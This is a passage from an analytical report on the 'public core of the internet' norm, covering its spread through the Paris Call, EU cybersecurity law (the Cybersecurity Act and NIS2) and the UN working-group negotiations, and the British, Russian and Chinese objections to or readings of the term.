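The eight others at the launch were Norway, Switzerland, Japan, Mexico, Chile, Lebanon, Morocco and South Korea. Canada also pledged its support that month. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions* (2020) gives a higher figure, "over 95 governments" in May 2020, which presumably includes local governments and public authorities. According to Broeders and Sukumar's *Core concerns* (2024), the number of states was still 81 in late 2023.

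China, Russia and the United States did not sign at the launch. Woodcock had named the same three countries a year earlier as the exceptions to the idea's popularity. The Tashkent Times attributed their absence to a general reluctance to set standards for cyber weapons. The United States joined three years later. According to GigaLaw's *U.S. Joins 80 Countries in International Agreement on Cybersecurity* (2021), Vice President Kamala Harris announced the decision in Paris in November 2021, after the Trump administration had declined to sign. The European Union joined as a body at the same time, according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen announces the EU will join the Paris Call* (2021), though all its member states had already signed.

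Russia, China and India have not joined the Paris Call, and the German Marshall Fund found Africa and Asia underrepresented in 2021. Companies could join without their governments, as Huawei did in 2019. A government's absence is weak evidence of its view of the public core, because supporters must accept all nine principles and the preamble. A government could have refused solely because it rejected the sentence on the law of armed conflict. Signing is also not proof that a government favored every part, since Britain, still an EU member at the launch, later objected to the term "public core".

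### What the working groups added

In 2021, six working groups tried to turn the Paris Call's principles into something supporters could use. Working Group 4, led by Microsoft, the security company F-Secure and the University of Florence, dealt with norms. Its report, *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021), consists of recommendations from workshops. Those on the public core are mostly advice on how to persuade governments to support the norm.

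The group wanted advocates to insist on the term "public core" rather than "critical infrastructure", which UN negotiators preferred. "Public core" was meant to avoid the dispute over which infrastructure is critical. The group also pointed out that a state can nationalise infrastructure in a crisis, so the term "critical infrastructure" could weaken the multistakeholder model. It warned against calling cyberspace a global commons, a broader claim that the norm does not depend on.

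Two of the recommendations were meant to reassure governments. One was that advocates should tell them the term would not hinder police work or intelligence collection, "as some actors incorrectly believe". This fits the commission's text, which does not protect confidentiality. The other was that advocates should explain that the norm creates no new obligations of due diligence, meaning a duty to stop harmful activity on one's own territory, because developing countries in particular feared that it would. This is harder to reconcile with the text, since the commission asked states not to "knowingly allow" attacks. Both recommendations suggest that supporters were promoting the norm partly by stressing how little states would have to change.

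The group did not say which incidents would count as violations. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which had helped run the commission, planned to address that in a separate "community of interest" on the public core. According to the Paris Call site, members would refine the concept, look at ways to monitor it and develop "common understandings of violations".

The fifth working group came closer to measurement. The same centre worked with the CyberPeace Institute and GEODE, a French research centre that Douzet directs, to design a method for an index of stability in cyberspace. According to the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies' *Building a Cyberstability Index*, they lacked accessible data. Paris Call Working Group 5 (2022) also listed the role of confidentiality as still to be clarified. Much of this work fell to people and organisations that had been close to the commission from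 the start.

### The Call in 2025 and 2026

The Call still exists, but its organisers have turned to artificial intelligence. The Paris Peace Forum, now a permanent organisation, hosts the Call's secretariat. In November 2024 it set up a Strategic Foresight Hub under the Call's name, which held five workshops and surveyed 50 people and organisations in 20 countries. The resulting paper, *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet 2025), is about the hostile use of AI, above all in cyber attacks. In July 2026 the Forum started INTAiC, a network on the same problem, "building on the spirit of the Paris Call" but under its own name (Paris Peace Forum 2026). The newest notice on the Call's home page dates from November 2021 and welcomes the United States and the EU.

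Macron reused the name for a separate declaration on 9 November 2026, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its list of the earlier initiatives it builds on does not include the 2018 Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies the day after the meeting. The United States and China did not sign this declaration either.

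### The charge that signing costs nothing

The obvious criticism of the 2018 Call is that supporters give up nothing by joining. The German Marshall Fund, though friendly to the Call, concedes that compliance is voluntary and "unmonitored", that nobody has a way to press signatories to follow the principles, and that some may break them without noticing. In the statement announcing that it had signed, the Internet Society cautioned that cybersecurity will not come "from a treaty or declaration". Rice and Lindsey Curtet, in a piece published under the Call's name, observe that voluntary norms without enforcement have limited real-world effect.

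The charge is right about observance, but signing must have had some drawback, or the United States would not have waited three years and Russia and China would have had no reason to stay away. One drawback is that critics can quote the text against a state that signed it. How much that matters for the public core is uncertain, because the threshold clause makes it easy for a signatory to argue that an operation was not "substantial".

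Defenders of the Call can reply that its purpose was to make the phrase ordinary diplomatic language, and that this happened. Broeders and Sukumar trace the idea from the Call into EU law, two UN reports and the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a 2022 American initiative signed by more than 65 states. They regard such wide acceptance as a sign of *opinio juris*, the belief among states that a practice is legally required. Customary international law requires both this belief and actual state practice. Their reading seems generous for a declaration that its sponsors deliberately called political, and Broeders and Sukumar themselves conclude that the norm's value is so far "political, but not legal".

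The reply is also hard to test. The commission, the Dutch government and the EU were promoting the same idea in the same years, so nobody can say how much of its spread is due to the Call. The 2022 declaration uses the phrase "technical infrastructure" rather than "public core". The Call clearly added a long list of governments that had endorsed the term before the UN negotiations began in 2019. But it could not ensure that they agreed on what the term meant, or prevent others from using it. In 2021 Russia, which never signed the Call, used "public core" in a proposal to put governments in charge of critical internet resources.

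## How the norm entered EU law and EU statements

When the Paris Call opened for signature in November 2018, the EU's legislators were already negotiating the Cybersecurity Act, which would contain the words "public core". The Act, adopted the following April, mainly gives ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a permanent mandate and sets up a system of security certificates for digital products and services. The public core appears in one item on the agency's list of tasks and in one paragraph of the preamble.

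### A commissioner's amendment

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, each decide what they want changed and then negotiate a common text. The European Commission published this draft on 13 September 2017, ten weeks before the GCSC issued its norm, and the draft had no paragraph on the public core. The paragraph appears as Recital 13a in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), which contains the text agreed with Parliament that December. The letter shows that the recital was not in the original proposal, because EU drafters add a letter to the number when they insert a new recital.

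The words probably came from Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal member of the European Parliament who also sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC). The GCSC's *Motion for resolution to support the GCSC and Public Core Norm* (2018) describes the amendments she had proposed to the draft law on ENISA by May 2018. They endorsed the norm and called protection of the public core "an emerging norm" that the GCSC supported. Schaake also proposed changes to a separate, non-binding parliamentary resolution on cyber defence, and one of them repeated the GCSC's prohibition almost word for word.

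Her text overstated the GCSC's standing. It traced the body's mandate to the 2015 conference in The Hague, but the idea for the GCSC grew out of that conference without the conference giving it a mandate. It also cited a "5th Report" of the UN's governmental experts, though the fifth group broke up in 2017 without a report. The GCSC's announcement introduced Schaake as a member of Parliament and included press tributes to her influence, but did not mention that she was a GCSC commissioner.

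How her amendments became the final wording is less clear. The Council is an unlikely source. Its working party had met 12 times and produced eight revised drafts by late May, but according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), the discussions centred on ENISA's operational role and certification's effect on the market. Parliament's industry committee published its own amendments on 30 July. CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2018), a bulletin from the association of Europe's national domain registries, reported that the committee had inserted a reference to all top-level domains and given ENISA a larger role in policy on running the DNS. Both points appear in the December recital that defines the public core, so the recital very likely came through the committee. It no longer included the GCSC's name or the phrase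 "emerging norm".

Few people seem to have paid attention to the public core wording. The official summary of the committee's report, the European Parliament's *EU Cybersecurity Agency (ENISA) and information and communication technology cybersecurity certification* (2018), describes the agency's main tasks without mentioning the public core. The lack of attention may have helped, since an uncontested phrase can survive months of bargaining over other issues. The GCSC also had a more direct route in Brussels than in Paris, because one of its members could propose the wording herself.

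### A task in place of a prohibition

Under Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), ENISA helps member states and EU bodies develop and promote cybersecurity policies on "sustaining the general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". Eleven consecutive words match the GCSC's norm, compared with eighteen in the Paris Call, and all eleven describe what is to be protected. The Act does not mention an attacker, and it contains no "should not" and no threshold clause. A member state can decline ENISA's help without breaching the Act.

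The word "or" looks like a leftover from the norm. It makes a prohibition strict, because damage to either "availability or integrity" breaks the rule, but it makes little sense in a task. An agency that kept the internet available while anyone could tamper with it would have done only half the job. Somebody drafting the task from scratch would surely have written "and".

EU legislators could not easily have put the prohibition in this Act. The Act's legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and Article 1(2) leaves untouched the member states' competences in defence, national security and criminal law. The norm was meant to restrain intelligence services and military commands, which work in those fields. A European agency that corrupted the global routing system would violate the norm but not Article 5(3).

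The change was an improvement in one respect, because a policy for sustaining the core has to deal with accidents, which the norm leaves out. The policies in Article 5(3) are a natural place for measures to prevent routing leaks like the one that cut off YouTube in 2008.

Recital 23, the final version of Recital 13a, defines the public core as the open internet's "main protocols and infrastructure, which are a global public good". ENISA should support its security and stability. The recital gives examples but says the list is not complete:

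- key protocols, in particular DNS, BGP and IPv6 (the newer version of internet addressing)
- the operation of the domain name system, including all top-level domains
- the operation of the root zone, which is the master list that tells computers where to find each top-level domain

The recital's list is closer to the short one from the 2016 workshop in The Hague than to the long one the GCSC had just issued in Bratislava. It doesn't mention certificates or cables, though "infrastructure" could include both. IPv6 is an odd choice for a list of things to protect from attack. European officials had been urging networks to adopt it for a decade, and its inclusion suggests the drafters were thinking about modernising the internet as well as defending it.

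### What ENISA did with the task

ENISA had worked on these systems long before 2019. It published a guide to deploying DNSSEC in 2010 and a study of how resilient the connections between networks are in 2011. In May 2019, weeks before the Act took effect, it recommended seven steps for making BGP more secure. In 2022 it published a report on the security and privacy of public DNS resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, and in 2023 one on undersea cables.

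All of this is technical advice to operators and governments. Article 5(3) put the work on a firmer legal footing, but ENISA could probably have done all of it without the new task. The agency has no power to investigate an attack on the public core as a breach of a norm, or to declare that a state has committed one.

### Britain's objection

On 29 March 2019, as the Council prepared to adopt the Act, it circulated a formal statement by the United Kingdom, which appears in full in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on ENISA* (2019). (This was also the day on which Britain had originally been due to leave the EU.) Britain recorded its support for the Act and its commitment to international cooperation on the security and stability of cyberspace. It then declared that it "does not recognise the term 'public core'" in either Article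 5(3) or Recital 23, and gave its reasons:

- The internet is a network of networks, so it has no core.
- The language "could be used to promote fragmentation of the internet", which would harm positions taken by the EU and by member states that want to avoid this.
- The word "public" can be interpreted as meaning that governments are responsible for the internet, contrary to the multistakeholder model that the EU and its members support.

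Britain wanted further discussion of how to talk about "the core functions that underpin the normal operation of the internet". It ended by repeating its belief in the multistakeholder approach and promising to keep working with partners for a free, open, peaceful and secure cyberspace.

The claim that the internet has no core is the least convincing of these. Internet traffic does not pass through a single centre, but the recital defined the core by what it does, and every network relies on the same basic protocols and, in practice, on one root zone. Britain's preferred description, functions that underpin the internet's normal operation, is almost the same as the recital's, so on this point Britain accepted the idea but objected to the word "core".

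Britain did not explain how the phrase would promote fragmentation. Presumably it feared that a government asked to protect a core would claim control over the part inside its borders. That spring, the Russian parliament was considering a "sovereign internet" bill, which provided for central control of routing and a national domain name system on the grounds that the country had to be protected from outside threats. An internationally approved duty to protect the core could have given the bill's supporters a better argument, although rejecting the phrase in an EU regulation would not have stopped such a law.

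The worry about "public" seems to me the best founded, because the word can mean shared by everyone, as Broeders intended, or owned or run by governments. The Act did little to remove the ambiguity. It made a government agency responsible for the public core, and included the operation of the root zone, which ICANN and an American company, Verisign, manage. The summer before, CENTR had presented the committee's report to the national registries, which run parts of the core, as an expansion of the law's scope to them, and had not discussed any protection from attack. Russia's 2021 proposal for government control of critical internet resources used "public core" in just the way Britain had feared.

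Britain had already endorsed the term when it supported the Paris Call in November, four and a half months earlier. The British statement does not mention this. The two positions are partly compatible, because the Call is non-binding and gives no public agency a role, so it is less likely to suggest that governments run the internet. But the objection that the internet has no core, if correct, applies equally to the Call. Perhaps British officials accepted the phrase in Paris as a small part of a package they liked, and examined it more closely once it was about to become law.

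The statement did not change the Act. The Council could adopt the Act by qualified majority, so Britain had no veto, and the EU's Court of Justice had held in *Antonissen* (1991) that a declaration in the Council's minutes cannot affect the meaning of a law whose text does not refer to it. The statement mattered more for diplomacy. New UN talks on cyber norms were due to begin that June, and a joint EU position on foreign policy normally needs every member's consent. Britain could therefore keep the term out of any such position until it left the EU at the end of January 2020.

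### The NIS2 Directive

By the end of 2020 the European Commission was using the phrase without prompting from Parliament, in its draft of a second law, the NIS2 Directive. The directive, adopted on 14 December 2022, sets security requirements for organisations in important sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and obliges each member state to have a national cybersecurity strategy. Under Article 7(2)(d), the strategy must include policies for sustaining the "general availability, integrity and confidentiality" of the public core of the open internet and, where relevant, the security of undersea communications cables. The draft had mentioned only availability and integrity, and negotiators added confidentiality and the cables.

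| | GCSC norm, 2017 | Cybersecurity Act, 2019 | NIS2 Directive, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | State and non-state actors | ENISA | Member states |
| What they must do | Not damage the core or knowingly allow damage | Help others develop and promote policies | Adopt policies |
| Threshold clause | "intentionally and substantially" | None | None |
| Properties protected | Availability or integrity | Availability or integrity | Availability, integrity and confidentiality |
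| Undersea cables | In the GCSC's definition | Not named | Named |
| Legal force | None | Binding on ENISA | Binding on member states |

The directive is the strongest legal text on the public core because it requires every member state to have policies on the subject. But each government decides how ambitious its policies are, and the directive sets no minimum for the security of routing or the root.

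The directive adds confidentiality, which the GCSC had left out, but this does not turn the norm into a rule against spying. Member states must have defensive policies for protecting the confidentiality of the public core. The directive does not affect their responsibility for national security, so a country could encrypt the traffic on its own cables, have its intelligence service tap another country's, and still comply with Article 7.

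The preamble asks that national strategies map the risks to undersea cables and the measures for dealing with them, and that operators report incidents. This gives governments a definite task, which a general reference to the public core does not. Mentioning cables also brings EU law closer to the GCSC's definition of the public core, which included them from the start.

The same negotiations gave some support to Britain's concern about government responsibility. The European Commission's draft would have placed the operators of root name servers under EU supervision. Most of these operators are American, and one is the US Army. They objected that this would put a globally shared system under one jurisdiction's rules, and the final directive exempts root name servers. The episode shows that a legislature can protect the internet's core by regulating its operators, whether or not anyone is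 attacking them. It is not evidence that the words "public core" caused the attempt, since the draft covered many kinds of digital infrastructure.

Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law. That November, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

### Sanctions and diplomatic statements

The EU has a legal instrument aimed at attackers, but it does not use the term "public core". On 17 May 2019, a month after the date of the Cybersecurity Act, the Council created a sanctions regime for cyber attacks that threaten the EU or its members. The Council can freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for such attacks and bar individuals from entering the EU. The regime covers attacks on critical infrastructure, including undersea cables, and on essential services, including digital infrastructure.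 It therefore covers attacks on much of the public core.

The attack must have a "significant effect". The Council was more precise about this threshold than the GCSC was about "substantially", listing factors to weigh such as the number of people and member states affected, the economic loss and the amount of data stolen. The regime also covers the interception of data, which the GCSC's norm does not forbid. But it applies only to threats from outside the EU, so it could not be used against a member state's own services for attacking the public core.

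EU policy documents, meanwhile, focused mostly on making the core more resilient. In the cybersecurity strategy of 16 December 2020, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief promised a contingency plan for "extreme scenarios" affecting the global DNS root system. They also proposed a European public DNS resolver, because users increasingly depended on a few large foreign ones. The resulting service, DNS4EU, opened to the public in 2025. In its conclusions of 22 March 2021 on the strategy, the Council called for faster adoption of key internet security standards. These measures all defend or strengthen the system, in the spirit of Article 5(3), but do not address what European governments may do to other people's networks.

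The EU's clearest statement of restraint came a year later, in the Declaration for the Future of the Internet of 28 April 2022, a political text supported by the European Commission and all member states. Its signatories promise to refrain from undermining the "technical infrastructure essential to the general availability and integrity of the Internet". This is recognisably the GCSC's idea, and it restores the commitment to refrain, which the Paris Call had changed to "prevent". But the Declaration avoids the words "public core", even though the EU had joined the Call, which uses them, five months earlier. EU law, by contrast, uses the term but doesn't include the prohibition. European governments were also pressing for the idea at the UN, where the wording changed again.

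### The proposal of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act. Recital 14 of its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) keeps the 2019 definition of the public core almost unchanged, including the phrase "global public good", but the instructions that follow the definition are different.

Under the draft, ENISA would support the core's resilience as well as its security by promoting best practices, guidance and cooperation. The draft keeps the same three key protocols but now refers to their "secure deployment and operation", which suits IPv6 better. It no longer lists the root zone. ENISA would also have to act "in accordance with established global, multistakeholder Internet governance arrangements" and respect the roles of the international technical bodies.

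These changes address much of what Britain complained about in 2019, whether or not the drafters had Britain in mind. A government could hardly cite the new recital as evidence that the EU wants public authorities to run the internet. But the recital keeps both disputed words and does not address the complaint that the internet has no core.

The public core remains a minor subject in the proposal. The European Commission describes four main areas of work for ENISA: helping to implement EU law, operational cooperation, certification and standards, and training a cybersecurity workforce. Its article-by-article explanation of the agency's tasks does not mention the core. A recital can guide how a law's articles are read, but it cannot create a task by itself. ENISA's overall budget would average about €49 million a year from 2028 to 2034, 81.5 percent more than in 2025.

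The draft also discusses norms and the public core separately. Recital 23 calls for closer international cooperation, including "to define common norms of behaviour", and asks ENISA to provide expertise, but it does not name the public core norm, from which Recital 14 took its central term. Read on its own, the draft presents the public core as a set of systems that need maintenance and advice. Article 1(4) again leaves national security to the member states.

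The proposal's strictest obligations concern suppliers. The European Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and telecom operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, within 36 months for mobile networks. The GCSC had included the supply chain of routing equipment in its definition of the core, so these rules would protect some of the same things. They would be framed as supply-chain rules, however, and would carry bans and penalties that the provisions on the public core have never had.

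The proposal becomes law only if both Parliament and the Council agree to it. The 2019 Act, including the "or" in Article 5(3), applies until a replacement takes effect.

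## How the norm was reworded and disputed at the United Nations

The Netherlands took the public core norm to both of the UN groups that began work in 2019, but it asked for less than the GCSC had proposed. It submitted the commission's sentence in full as "guidance for implementation" of the 2015 norm against attacks on critical infrastructure, which UN documents call norm 13(f). The public core would then also have come under norm 13(g), which asks states to protect their own infrastructure. The Dutch were not asking for a twelfth norm. Some states had signalled that they wanted help in applying the existing 11 and no new ones, as Broeders (2021) reports in *The (im)possibilities of addressing election interference and the public core*. (The Dutch foreign ministry funded his paper, and the concept was his to begin with.)

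### Two groups with one agenda

Broeders estimates that the mandates of the OEWG and the new GGE overlapped by about 90 percent. But the OEWG debated in public and posted states' written comments online, while the GGE's 25 experts met in private. Almost everything known about the argument over the public core therefore comes from the OEWG.

Even that record has gaps. Broeders warns that states with few cyber diplomats may not put their views in writing, and that others keep quiet as a negotiating tactic. After the pandemic began, the OEWG held its informal sessions online and out of public view.

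Companies, researchers and civil society groups put their views to states at an informal three-day meeting in December 2019. David Koh, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, chaired the meeting. His agency had helped fund the GCSC.

### The first draft and the comments on it

The OEWG's chair, the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, published a "pre-draft" of its report on 11 March 2020, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that advised on the talks. The pre-draft listed a proposal that the public core's general availability or integrity "should be protected". This wording kept the name "public core" but no longer included the prohibition, and it did not specify who should protect the core or from whom.

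The pre-draft also contained Singapore's idea that states could treat "supranational" critical information infrastructure as a special category and share responsibility for protecting it. Critical information infrastructure consists of the networks and systems on which other vital services depend.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace counted 18 of the 49 comments from states as referring to the public core, directly or indirectly, and took this as evidence of a "common concern". But some of the states that mentioned the term were objecting to it.

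Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the EU supported including the public core. China replied that time was short and that the group should avoid "concepts that have not gained global consensus yet", giving "public core" as its example. Britain, which had rejected the term in 2019, said it remained concerned about the idea of the internet having a public core, though it fully supported protecting the internet's general availability. These objections were about procedure and vocabulary respectively. Neither government argued that states should be free to attack the domain name system, which left room for a version of the norm that did not use the term.

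Singapore's word, "supranational", fared worse. The United States pointed out that delegates were using "supranational", "trans-border" and "transnational", perhaps interchangeably, and was unsure what a "special category" with shared responsibility would mean. Estonia observed that most such infrastructure lies within some country's jurisdiction. Japan feared that unclear concepts would lead states to undervalue national infrastructure. Broeders and Sukumar add that France also opposed the word, and that the opponents objected because "supranational" suggests an authority above the state.

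Three of these four governments had helped fund the GCSC, and France had launched the Paris Call. They supported the norm but would not accept an adjective that might weaken their claim to the cables and servers in their territory.

Lauber's revised text of May 2020, the United Nations' *Second "Pre-draft" of the report of the OEWG* (2020), kept "public core" in its list of proposals. The chapter on norms replaced "supranational" with "transborder". In the chapter on threats, Lauber mentioned all three adjectives without choosing between them.

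### How the name disappeared

The pandemic delayed the OEWG's final session from July 2020 to March 2021. Lauber issued the next full text, the United Nations' *Draft substantive report (zero draft)* (2021), in January, and it no longer contained the words "public core". According to Broeders, the draft referred to protecting critical infrastructure that crosses borders, and to ensuring the general availability and integrity of "the Internet". The published comments do not show who had the term removed, but China and Britain had both objected to it in writing.

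The zero draft kept this passage in a "discussion" section, where Lauber put points that lacked full agreement. In the next draft he gathered all the discussion sections into a separate part of the report, and in the last version he moved them into a chair's summary, which needed nobody's consent. Most disputed proposals left the agreed text in this way. The passage on the internet instead moved into the part that every state had to accept, which it probably could not have done under its old name.

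The OEWG adopted its report by consensus on 12 March 2021. The text, in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2021), mentions the internet's availability and integrity twice. In the chapter on threats, states concluded that malicious activities against critical infrastructure that "impact the general availability or integrity of the Internet" are "a real and growing concern". In the chapter on norms, they agreed on the need to protect all critical infrastructure, "along with endeavouring to ensure the general availability and integrity of the Internet".

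The second passage is a subordinate clause in a sentence mainly about protecting hospitals during the pandemic. The word "endeavouring" commits states only to try, and the clause does not mention attacks by anyone, including the states that agreed to it. A few paragraphs later, states repeat the 2015 prohibition on damaging critical infrastructure but do not say that it covers the internet's shared systems.

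The GCSC's full sentence appears only in an annex of national proposals, submitted by the Netherlands. The annex also contains China's proposals, including one that states should take part in managing and distributing international internet resources "on equal footings". Iran wanted states to have a larger role in governing the ICT environment worldwide. None of this had consensus, but states agreed that future UN processes should consider the proposals further.

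### The experts' version

The GGE finished on 28 May 2021, eleven weeks after the OEWG. As Broeders had expected, the smaller group was more precise. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021) expresses specific concern about malicious activity affecting "the technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet". Its guidance on norm 13(f) adds that critical infrastructure "may also refer to those infrastructures that provide services across several States", and gives this technical infrastructure as the example.

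The formula had appeared earlier in a Canadian proposal to the OEWG, under which critical infrastructure "could also include" technical infrastructure essential to elections and to the internet's general availability or integrity. Canada added a disclaimer that naming some kinds of infrastructure does not condone attacks on others, and the experts' report contains a nearly identical one. Canada had no expert in the GGE, so either the group's members borrowed from the Canadian proposal or they and Canada used a common draft.

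The GCSC also seems to have contributed the other half of the new phrase. Its 2018 norm on elections protects "the technical infrastructure essential to elections, referenda or plebiscites". The words that replaced "public core" combine "technical infrastructure essential to" from that norm with "general availability or integrity" from the public core norm.

The experts went further than the OEWG on states' own conduct. They encouraged states to adopt policies and laws ensuring that any operation that may affect another state's critical infrastructure is consistent with norm 13(f) and subject to "comprehensive review and oversight". They also suggested that states hosting infrastructure used by others could work with its owners and operators across borders to make it more secure.

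| | GCSC norm, 2019 | OEWG report, 2021 | GGE report, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text protects | Public core of the internet | The internet | Technical infrastructure essential to the internet |
| Its place | A separate norm | A clause in a paragraph on critical infrastructure | An example under norm 13(f) |
| Who should act | State and non-state actors | States | States |
| What they should do | Not damage it or knowingly allow damage | Endeavour to ensure availability and integrity | Not damage or impair it, where it counts as critical infrastructure |
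| Threshold | "intentionally and substantially" | None | "intentionally damages" or "otherwise impairs" |
| Only acts already contrary to international law? | No | Not applicable | Yes |

### What the rewording gained and lost

The main gain in March 2021 was agreement by every UN member state, including Russia, China and the United States. Fewer than 80 states had signed the Paris Call by then, and none of those three had. After the agreement, no government could easily claim that the internet's general availability was outside the UN's security talks.

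Treating the public core as critical infrastructure also brought it under other UN norms. Under norm 13(h), for example, states should respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, so a country whose internet exchange points were under attack could request help. The GCSC's norm has no comparable provision for victims.

Norm 13(f) also lacks the word "substantially", and it covers conduct that "otherwise impairs" infrastructure as well as intentional damage. As worded, it could apply to smaller attacks than the GCSC's norm does. But it covers only conduct that already violates a state's obligations under international law, and Broeders and Sukumar argue that operations against the public core are not unlawful in themselves. A government that attacked the core could therefore deny that the norm applied.

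With the separate norm gone, protection depended on what counts as critical infrastructure. The GGE wrote only that the term "may" cover the internet's technical infrastructure, and repeated that each state decides what is critical "within its jurisdiction". A state can designate a cable landing station this way, but no state can designate BGP or the DNS protocol, because they fall under no state's jurisdiction. These protocols were what Broeders had most wanted to protect in 2015.

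The Netherlands proposed the sentence as guidance on norm 13(f), not as a separate norm, and did not get it adopted. If it had succeeded, "public core", the threshold clause and the reference to non-state actors would all have become agreed guidance.

The UN passages also omit the GCSC's definition. Without it, "technical infrastructure essential to" the internet could mean a few root servers or everything on the Bratislava list. Neither passage mentions certificates or encryption, so a state could accept both and still deny that they cover an attack on a certificate authority.

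People who had worked for the norm disagreed about how much the name mattered. At a session of the Internet Governance Forum in December 2021, recorded in IGF's *Protecting the Public Core* (2021), the Dutch diplomat Ingmar Snabilie said that such reports use different wording because that is how negotiators find consensus, and he treated the new phrases as references to the public core. Alexander Klimburg, the GCSC's director, found it unfortunate that the OEWG had used "critical information infrastructure" instead, and thought this might have repercussions. Sheetal Kumar of Global Partners Digital, a civil society group, wanted campaigners to point to particular government actions and show how those actions undermined the norm, which is harder to do when the norm has no name and appears only in a subordinate clause.

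The GCSC publicly welcomed the outcome, writing that both UN reports had "echoed" its call on states to abstain from interfering with the internet's general availability and integrity. This is accurate for the GGE report if one reads the example together with norm 13(f), but it overstates the OEWG report, in which states promised only to try to maintain the internet's availability and integrity.

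### Russia's and China's readings

The UN had dropped the phrase "public core", but Russia soon used it. On 9 September 2021, six months after joining the OEWG's consensus, Russia submitted a paper to a working group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The paper was about the risks of how the internet was then run. As the GCSC quotes it, Russia pointed to "uncontrolled militarization" and increasingly powerful cybercriminals, and concluded that "it is the states that must act as guarantors" of the public core's stability and integrity.

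According to Broeders and Sukumar, Russia was arguing for a treaty it had long wanted, which would transfer the administration of critical internet resources from the multistakeholder model to governments.

Russia's argument starts from two claims the GCSC had made itself, that everyone depends on the public core and that the core is under threat. Russia added that protecting people from attack is a state's job, and inferred that states should be in charge of the core. The norm's wording gives this some support, because a state that should not "knowingly allow" attacks already has a policing role. The last step is weak, because a government can pursue people who attack the domain name system without deciding who administers it, just as police protect banks from robbers without running the banks.

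Broeders and Sukumar, citing Fung (2022), report that Chinese scholars used the ambiguity of the public core concept to turn a norm about the security of infrastructure into one about the security of the state. This fits the Chinese doctrine of cyber sovereignty, under which each state controls the internet within its borders. On that reading, protecting the core could justify tighter national control over it. These scholars were not officials, however, and the Chinese government had said in 2020 that the term should stay out of the UN report, whereas Russia wanted to use it.

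At the December 2021 session, Amir Mokabberi, a participant, asked whether non-interference with the public core was simply part of state sovereignty. He also complained that ICANN is under US jurisdiction. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a GCSC commissioner, answered that sovereignty applies to public policy about the internet but not to its technical resources, which he compared to air. He said that there is no Chinese or American air, and that bringing geopolitical conflicts into the management of these resources would be like polluting the air.

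Kleinwächter also likened the core to the "common heritage of mankind", the legal status of the deep seabed. Klimburg placed it somewhere between that and the high seas. The seabed comparison is risky for defenders of the multistakeholder model because an intergovernmental body, the International Seabed Authority, controls mining there, and a Russian diplomat could cite that as a precedent for intergovernmental control.

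Anriette Esterhuysen, another commissioner, was more willing to admit a problem with the wording. She said some governments understand "public" to mean control within national borders, and she thought one of the main tasks ahead was to find concepts with a more universal meaning.

### The commission's reply

The GCSC published its clarification on 22 September 2021, thirteen days after the date of the Russian paper. In it, the GCSC complained that some proposals reproduced the norm in full, and even cited the definition, but ignored the commission's commitment to the multistakeholder model.

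One of the commission's arguments was that the norm is "primarily a norm of restraint, and largely orientated towards states". Russia had blamed cybercriminals, but the commission replied that state-backed or state-affiliated groups were responsible in the vast majority of past cases to which the norm might apply. It counted only one probable cybercrime, the 2016 attack on Dyn, and thought even that might have been vandalism. The commission reasoned that if states are the main threat to the core, they are poorly suited to be its only guarantors.

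The clarification names only a handful of incidents, and the commission does not explain how it selected them. Attribution is often uncertain. But Russia's case depends on criminals being the main danger, and the commission at least gave examples to the contrary. Russia could answer that a treaty would bind the states doing the damage. The commission did not address that point, though a treaty could ban attacks without giving governments control of the domain name system.

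The commission also argued that the norm presupposes the multistakeholder model. Its definition of the public core includes setting and maintaining standards for routing, naming and cryptography. Non-state bodies do most of that work, for example the Internet Engineering Task Force, where engineers agree on the internet's protocols. A government takeover would therefore disrupt part of what the norm protects.

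The definition supports this argument well, but the norm itself is one sentence that does not mention standards bodies or who should run anything. Governments could accept that sentence without the definition's list, as the Paris Call's supporters had done. After UN negotiators also left out the definition, the commission's best textual evidence for the multistakeholder model was in a document that no state had agreed to.

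The commission also relied on the Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted at a UN summit in 2005. The Agenda distinguishes the "development" of the internet, in which the private sector leads, from its "use". The commission argued that attacks on the core are a problem of use, so everyone should identify and condemn them rather than change who manages the system. It defended the multistakeholder model on practical grounds, saying that states acting mostly alone cannot keep cyberspace stable.

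### Could tighter drafting have prevented this?

Britain objected to the word "public" in March 2019, warning the GCSC that it could imply government responsibility. The commission made two other changes to the sentence before publishing its final report more than seven months later, but it kept "public."

Russia's argument depends on the claim that something vital needs a guarantor, which applies equally to a "public core" and to "technical infrastructure". Replacing "public" with "shared" or "common" would have removed one ambiguity but left that argument intact. The UN's choice of "technical infrastructure" may even suit the argument better, because states are used to designating and protecting critical infrastructure under their own jurisdiction, and the GGE's guidance on norm 13(f) calls such infrastructure "a national asset".

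If the norm had addressed only states and had not mentioned what they "allow", governments would have found it harder to turn into a grant of authority. "States should not damage the public core" gives a government nothing to administer. But that wording would also have let states tolerate criminals or proxies who attack the core from their territory, a serious weakness to accept for the sake of clarity.

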